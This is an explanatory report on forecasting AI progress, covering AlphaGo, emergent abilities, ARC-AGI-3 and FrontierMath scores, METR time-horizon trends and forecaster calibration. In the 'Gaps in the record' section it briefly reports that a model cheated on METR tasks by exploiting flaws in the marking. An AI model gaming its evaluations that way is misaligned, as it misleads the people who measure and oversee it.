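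Yudkowsky also took AlphaGo's success as a sign that fairly simple algorithms were getting close to something basic in human learning, since people learn Go largely by intuition. This was weak evidence, because specialists had shaped AlphaGo's design and training around Go. The evidence became somewhat stronger when AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, though all three are two-player games with no hidden information.

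The main reply comes from people who expect smoother AI progress, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that anyone who can build something impressive today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Go may have been an exception because there was little money in it. When an advance would be worth a lot of money, many well-funded teams should already be competing, and they will usually find the intermediate steps first. Go-playing strength is also a measure of a single product feature, and Grace found that jumps were most common on measures of this kind.

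This reply explains why Go might be a poor guide to AI as a whole, but AlphaGo's own progress was still not smooth. A crowded field can also contain a promising technique that only one team is pursuing.

DeepMind's internal records could settle much of the dispute about Go. Issawiki asks how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best was. If strength rose steadily through dozens of versions as the team added people and chips, the public saw a jump mainly because DeepMind published only the end result. If strength jumped when the team combined two existing parts, that would strongly support Yudkowsky's explanation. Running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, as Brundage suggested, would also help.

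The only evidence about those earlier versions is weak. In a forum thread, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a player relayed a talk attendee's report that AlphaGo was at about 3 dan in February 2015. The same player guessed that it had reached 8 dan or more on the European scale by October. If both figures are right, the program gained about five ranks in eight months, several times the earlier public rate. But two data points are too few to tell whether it improved in one jump or in many small steps.

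### Decades below professional strength

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, but only about 19 months to get from the first win over a professional to AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, traces the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, the year AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0.

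Much of this contrast arises because professionals are close together in strength. computer-go.info equates a 1-dan professional with an amateur of 6⅓ dan and a 9-dan professional with an amateur of 9 dan, so the professional ranks span only 2⅔ of the roughly 38 stones between a 30-kyu beginner and the top. Even at the old pace of one stone a year, programs would have passed through those ranks in under three years. These figures are rough because the conversion assumes that a stone means the same at every level. Still, someone who started paying attention only when programs began to challenge professionals would have missed most of a long rise, and the end of it would have looked sudden.

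### What someone watching the matches could have known

By 2012, match results alone gave good reason to doubt that programs would need decades more to beat top Go professionals. Programs were within about four handicap stones of those players and had recently been gaining a stone a year. It was reasonable to expect a win by the early 2020s, and plausible that it would come in 2016.

By 2015, public results had become a misleading guide to how well the best Go programs could play. That November, the program DolBaram played Lian Xiao, a 7-dan professional. It lost with four extra stones, lost again with five, and won only with six. A month earlier, AlphaGo had beaten a professional without any extra stones, but the result was still secret.

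Readers of technical papers had more warning. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported that their neural network beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without using search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. By 2015, another network, whose developers included two members of the AlphaGo team, could predict 55% of expert moves. These readers could have seen that a new method was improving quickly, but not that DeepMind was about to succeed.

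The first match result that clearly pointed to a breakthrough in 2016 was AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, announced six weeks before Lee's first game. Even this result was easy to misjudge. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so a narrow win did not mean it had struggled. The games Lee studied were also several months old, and the version that played them was much weaker than the one he faced in Seoul.

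## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores

It is hard to say how sudden AlphaGo's rise was because DeepMind kept the results of its earlier versions to itself. Public benchmarks leave a better record. Evaluators test many models and usually publish the settings, so outsiders can often work out why a score rose. There are four possible causes:

| Cause | What changed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | A newer model does the tasks better | Compare both models on the same tasks, with the same conditions and scoring |
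| The scoring rule | The same answers earn different marks | Mark the old answers again under the new rule |
| The test conditions | The model has a different harness, prompt or budget | Run one model under both sets of conditions |
| The test itself | Someone added, removed or corrected tasks | Run one model on both versions |

Several of these often change at once. The most useful comparison changes only the model. If nobody has made that comparison, the next best evidence is a retest of the old model under the new conditions, because any rise in its score cannot come from greater ability.

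Even a fair comparison can make an improvement look broader than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Another risk is *contamination*, which happens when test questions, or material very like them, get into a model's training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier round of ARC tests, warns of new forms of contamination.

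### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

The best-known argument about sudden jumps comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability *emergent* if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In one example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every two- and three-digit arithmetic problem wrong, and accuracy rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

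Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

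| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 points to the all-or-nothing score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, a slightly smaller gain, adds 55 points. A score that gave partial credit would rise steadily throughout.

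Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how close it was to the correct one, the sharp rise became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

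Small tests can add to the effect. A model that solves 0.3% of problems has about a 74% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a weak ability can go undetected. Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests and found that some of the smaller GPT-3 models could do a little arithmetic.

However, people often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a proof is invalid if one step is false. Even if a model improves gradually, its usefulness can jump for someone who relies on ten-step answers, because a model that fails 65% of the time is nearly useless to them, while one that fails 10% of the time may be worth having.

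This objection and the reply from Schaeffer and colleagues are compatible. The all-or-nothing score shows when a model becomes useful for a task, and the accuracy of each step can signal this in advance, but only if someone has already found the right gradual measure. Wei and colleagues had noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because some jumps appeared on tasks with no intermediate steps.

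Later work has complicated the dispute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under gradual scoring rules. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as the right one.

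Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small models many times, changing only the random starting point, and found that some runs learned a task well while others of the same size hardly learned it. The chance of a good run rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in scores even though the chance of success had changed smoothly. Companies rarely train a frontier model from scratch many times, so outsiders usually see only one run.

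Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how suddenly new abilities appear. The scoring rule explains many of the early examples but, given the later results, probably not all of them. The debate is about differences between smaller and larger models, whereas news stories compare older models with newer ones. A newer model may differ in training methods and data as well as size, so a jump between two releases is not necessarily an emergent ability in Wei's sense.

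### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The results on ARC-AGI-3 contain both a large improvement in models and a large effect of test conditions. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. ARC Prize describes the *Standard harness* as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter harness* adds memory features designed by the model's maker, such as keeping the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. These are notable scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish:

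| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Standard column shows progress over time, because the models change while the harness stays broadly the same. Astra's two figures come from one model in the same month, so the difference between them shows the effect of the harness. The widely repeated comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% changes both the model and the harness, so it can't show how much each contributed.

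Astra's two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The 62.7% came from the maximum effort setting and the 99.9% from a lower one. ARC Prize's full results allow the harnesses to be compared at the same effort setting. Changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%, and by about 80 points at low effort, from 17.5% to 98.0%.

The Standard scores are not perfectly comparable either. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* explains that ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so some of the rise from 0.50% to 1.5% may come from the new prompt. Spending also differed, since the testing limit at that time was $10,000 and Astra's 62.7%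 run cost $26,098.

Such differences probably explain little of the later rise. ARC Prize introduced the new prompt before the score climbed from 1.5% to 62.7%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Opus 5's best possible score may have been higher, because ARC Prize had time to test only one effort setting on ARC-AGI-3. It is less clear how far the gain extends beyond these games. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has not explained the gain and that independent tests showed narrower gains. It suggests targeted training as a plausible factor.

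Results from harnesses built by outsiders suggest that older models could already do much of what they failed to do in official tests. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

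These figures should be discounted somewhat. ARC Prize has not verified them. The public games also seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them with the official harness and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. But the reruns cannot plausibly explain most of the difference between 13% and 95%.

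Whether a harness is fair is partly a matter of judgement. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark". He accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if evaluators report the settings and the cost. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter better indicates what a customer can get from a model, because OpenAI says its own products use the same memory features.

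By November 2026, several models had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not give the harness used for each score. Astra's listed score of 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% is its Standard result. A plot of the listed scores by date would therefore show a steeper rise in September than the models alone produced.

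### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its corrected problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives a July 2025 score of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three problems out of 48. The benchmark's questions changed while the scores were rising.

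Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected it several times in between. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch found in January 2026. One had a fault in its marking program, and when Epoch re-marked the old answers, five versions of OpenAI's models were credited with solving one more problem. The other had a fault in the question, so Epoch corrected the wording and reran every model that had scored above 10%. Only two model versions solved the corrected problem.

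A much larger revision followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. Astra's 97.6% and the scores from 2025 therefore come from different versions of the test.

The correction explains only a small part of the rise of more than 90 points. Most of it must have come from better models and the tools and computing time they had. If o4-mini's three successes were all on sound problems, it had solved 3 of roughly 29, or about 10%. If it had done equally well on the corrected problems, it would also have scored about 10% on the new version. Correcting the test probably matters more for strong models, which are more likely to solve a problem once its flaw is gone. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's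 blog post, reports a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the new version, apparently about 10 points above its old score.

Another concern is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Across two runs in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them from those 20. Its success rate was higher on the problems OpenAI didn't have, so there was no sign that access had helped. Astra scored 97.6%, so it must also have solved nearly all the problems Epoch held back, unless Epoch has since shared them.

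Those two runs also show how much luck affects scores on a small test. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% both times but did not solve exactly the same problems. Counting every problem it solved in either run raises the score to 17%. With fewer than 50 problems, each is worth at least 2 points, so a lead of a few points may mean little.

### Why scores start near zero and then climb steeply

New benchmarks start near zero largely because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. A test on which the best model already scores 60% would soon stop being useful. *ARC Prize 2025*, for example, states that the tasks in its tests should be hard for AI but easy for people. A low score at launch shows that the designers found a weakness, but it is little help in predicting how long the weakness will last.

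A score near zero doesn't show most improvement. ARC-AGI-3 launched with a best score of 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers two newer models, which scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%. Anyone watching only the leaderboard that spring would have seen no progress. Four months after the launch, the best score was 30%.

A benchmark score can climb steeply in the middle of its range even when the underlying pace of improvement is constant. The *odds* of a score are the score divided by its distance from 100%, so a score of 20% has odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Suppose a model's score starts at 0.5% and its odds double every month. At two-month intervals, the score would be 0.5%, 2%, 7%, 24%, 56%, 84% and 95%. It gains 7 points in the first four months and 49 in the next four. The climb is even faster if most of the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that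 can do one can soon do nearly all of them.

How far ahead of trend a result looks depends heavily on whether the trend is measured in percentage points or in odds. Between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and early July, the best Standard score rose from 0.50% to 7.78%. If the score had kept rising in a straight line, it would have reached Opus 5's 30.16% about ten months later than Opus 5 did. If the odds had kept doubling about every 26 days, it would have reached that score six or seven weeks later than Opus 5 did. The second estimate is more sensible for a score that cannot exceed 100%, though a trend based on so few results is weak.

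Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise especially steeply in the middle of the range for two reasons. First, the scoring rule squares efficiency, so a model that needs four times as many actions as a person gets only 6% for a level, while one that matches the person gets 100%. Second, models tend either to work out a game or to fail at it. A model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games eventually, but with many more wasted moves than people make. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical successful human tester on 96% of levels.

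ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models released between July and November 2026. Ten scored about 10% or less, six scored above 96%, and only three fell in between. Differences in harness may account for part of this gap, but the gap also means that a slightly better model can score far higher. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 84% and 82% on the older ARC-AGI-2, but 72% and 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

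Scores level off again once a benchmark is saturated. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 98.5% in June 2026 and still 98.5% in November, while the best listed score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 2% to 100%.

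## Extending a trend line, and what a jump does to it

Percentage scores stop at 100%, so forecasters who want to look years ahead need a measure with no upper limit. The best known is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Extending a fitted trend, or *trend extrapolation*, takes only simple arithmetic, but the forecast depends heavily on which results the forecaster includes, what shape of curve they fit and how they treat a new model that lands above the line.

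### From test results to a line on a chart

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow tester.
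2. Each AI model attempts every task six times, using a harness that gives it tools.
3. METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises.
4. The task length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots each horizon against the model's release date on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line through the models that led the field when they came out.

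If a task takes people *t* minutes and the model's horizon is *h* minutes, the curve in step 3 gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is 50% whatever β is. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon is 320 minutes. The model then has a 67% chance on a task of 160 minutes, 80% on one of 80 minutes and 33% on one of 640 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

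The curve averages results across very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs. Models usually finish much faster.

*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, objects that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people. Such a bias matters less for the trend than for any single horizon. If all the testers were twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would be the same. The slope would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is hard to rule out. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR had measured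 human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other 26 lengths were estimates.

### One starting point, three forecasts

*Time Horizon 1.1* put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. Starting from 320 minutes, they lead to very different places:

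| Data in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Date it reaches 167 hours, a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | About 1,600 hours | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |

In the first row, one year contains about 4.1 doublings, so the one-year forecast is 320 × 2^4.1, or roughly 5,560 minutes (93 hours). The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of 5 after one year and 23 after two. The longer record is steadier because it includes more models, but it relies heavily on a period that may no longer be relevant. The shorter record reflects a change of pace sooner, but a few unusual models can distort it.

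The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so at the 89-day pace, the forecast for one year later could be anywhere from 49 to 211 hours. An error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same amount, up to about six months between the two ends of the interval, while an error in the doubling time grows as the forecast extends further ahead.

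Extrapolating from the newest model instead of the fitted line can also change the forecast date. METR's original extrapolation had the horizon reaching a working month in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.5 with almost the same doubling time gives 2028, mainly because Opus 4.5 was already above the long-run line.

A newer result allows a partial check of the table's forecasts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that METR's November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The three rows of the table imply horizons of about 49, 24 and 14 hours for Astra's release in early September. A 40-hour week is closest to the fastest trend's 49 hours. But METR had changed its tasks again by then, so the old forecasts and the new result are not quite on the same scale.

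### One point above the line

Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The three doubling times imply roughly 7, 8 and 10 hours for that date. The model arrived about 11 weeks earlier than the trend since 2023 would predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records a forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had reached about half of that in February.

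The new point could mean that progress had sped up, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. All three trend lines pass through that interval. It was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show where its ability ended. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

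Even a perfectly accurate measurement would leave a second question open. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months, and a new model arrives with twice the horizon the trend implied. Progress may have taken a single step up and then returned to its old pace, or the pace itself may have doubled. The table shows both, along with a third possibility, that the result was a measurement error:

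| Months | Old trend | Measurement error | Single step | Faster slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 8 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
| 12 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |

At month 4, the last three columns are identical, so no analysis of that one point can tell them apart. Later points can, because they fall back to the old line after an error, run parallel to it after a step, and move further and further above it after a change of slope.

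Telling a step from a faster slope can take a while. According to a METR note by one of the original study's main authors, error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. At month 8, the step and the faster slope differ by only a factor of two, so a single new model might not show which one occurred. By month 12, they differ by a factor of four.

On the old trend, the horizon would reach 256 hours in month 24. A single step would bring that forward to month 20, and a faster slope would bring it forward to month 12. A forecaster who draws a steeper line through the first surprising result is assuming the faster slope before there is evidence for it, while one who keeps the old line is assuming that the result was an error.

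### Growth that might level off

An exponential curve and a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, look almost the same at first. The sigmoid rises faster and faster until its *inflection point*, halfway to the ceiling, and then rises more slowly. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow.

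The sigmoid fitted the data closely, with an average squared error of 27.37 compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. Those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm. If a curve gives 8 minutes for a model that managed 4, the squared error is 16. If it gives 320 minutes for a model that managed 160, the squared error is 25,600, although both misses are by a factor of two. Scoring in minutes therefore favours a curve that fits the few newest models, almost regardless of how well it fits the rest. Both curves were also scored only on the data used to fit them, which does not test how well they predict.

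Later models have ruled out this sigmoid. METR's older estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after the inflection point, were 94 and 109 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at around 100 minutes at its inflection point in June 2025, which puts its ceiling at roughly twice that, or 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 5 hours.

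Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, which treats a system's ability as a product:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability).

*Base ability* comes mainly from training larger models on more data. *Reasoning ability* comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in late 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. When one starts to level off, the other can be in its steepest phase, so their product can keep looking roughly exponential until both slow. On this account, the steady line on METR's chart came from one breakthrough taking over from another, and would end without a third.

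This model put the inflection points at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its predictions matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Reasoning is at half its final strength at its inflection point, so assuming base ability had already levelled off, the horizon could at most roughly double after that. Extending METR's slowest trend from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 11 hours in early July, so the plateau should be a little over 20 hours. If Astra can really do tasks that take about a working week, its horizon is already nearly twice that.

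The dates have therefore proved wrong, but the warning behind them still holds. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the data could not rule out a slowdown, and they did not claim their forecast was rigorous. Anyone could now fit a new sigmoid with a later inflection point. METR's reason for not using sigmoids supports part of their case. METR explains that when a fit has only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This makes a sigmoid useless for predicting when growth will stop, but it doesn't show that growth will continue.

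The curve could also bend upward. The METR note mentions an argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project includes such a bend. According to the note, changing the strength of the bend can move the model's predicted date for an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

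### Many benchmarks on one scale

METR's chart depends on one collection of tasks. Epoch AI takes a different approach with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

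1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of *C*, *D* and α that together best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and both have a slope of 2. X must then be 1 unit above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one. If model Y has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it is 1 unit above X. It would probably score about 98% on the easy benchmark, though nobody has tested it. This lets the index compare models released years apart, even if the early models would score zero on today's benchmarks and the recent models would score nearly 100% on the old ones.

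The index does not use dates to estimate capability, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When they split the trend into two straight lines, the best fit put the break in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. METR's data suggest a similar change in 2024, from a doubling time of about seven months to about four.

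The acceleration is more believable because it appears in two measures that draw largely on different tests, but it is still not certain. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data, it could usually detect a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Companies also began releasing reasoning models later in 2024, and a one-time jump at that point would have made the second line steeper even if the pace had then returned to normal.

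The question of whether a jump is a one-time step or a change in the trend's slope came up again in November 2026, when METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

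Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that, from public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR also had scores for three unreleased models. With these included, the estimated pace was about 1.9 times as fast, and a single jump no longer fitted the data. Later scores like these can distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend, but the public could not have seen them. Readers also have to take much of the study on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's view that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's own AI.

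METR's other November publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does not show the same acceleration. It reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, somewhat slower than the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR fitted in January to data since 2024. Both November results may be right, because they use different tasks and cover different models. This one covers the leading public models of several companies, while the other covers a single company's models, including unreleased ones.

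### Gaps in the record

METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. The highest and lowest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the 89-day pace. Choosing a different curve cannot make up for uncertainty this large in the newest and most informative point.

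Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though most of the models were the same.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the two suites using the seven systems in its sample that METR had measured on both. If one model had twice the horizon of another on the old suite, it tended to have about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one. Forecasters therefore cannot convert old results to the new scale by multiplying them all by the same number, and a chart that joins old and new results may bend where the test changed.

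Costa wanted to forecast AI milestones but found too little comparable evidence, so he audited the public record. His sample covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Most closed models had no compute estimate, and none of those released in 2026 did. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon.

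This gap makes the trend hard to explain as well as to extend. Someone who expects compute to grow more slowly after 2027 would want to know how much that would slow the growth of horizons. Seven systems are too few for estimating this effect, especially since algorithms and data improved at the same time.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's programme. These 52 results share tasks, human testers and methods, so an error in any of these could affect them all in the same direction. The record does not include every published result, and METR's share would be lower in one built around benchmarks like those in Epoch's index. Still, the 73% share shows how much forecasts based on time horizons rely on one organisation.

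A trend in one kind of work may also be a poor guide to another. The METR note reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

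Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even work inside AI companies does not follow METR's trend line. He cites OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that its models could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But for forecasting what AI will do in ordinary jobs, a slower trend in real work is more relevant than a faster one on self-contained, automatically marked tasks.

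## How well forecasters have anticipated AI progress

Forecasters can combine a trend line with their own judgement about whether the trend will bend, and use a probability to express how sure they are. Several contests and surveys have collected such forecasts about AI since 2021, and some can now be checked. Most of the well-known misses underestimated progress, but there are important exceptions.

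### Scoring a probability

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events, about ten of them should happen. The *Brier score* of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

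| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who says 50% every time will always average a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, while one who says 10% or 50% can expect 0.25.

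One surprise does not show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen. But a surprise is still evidence about whom to trust. If Ann gave the event a 40% chance and Bob gave it 5%, the outcome was eight times as likely under Ann's forecast as under Bob's.

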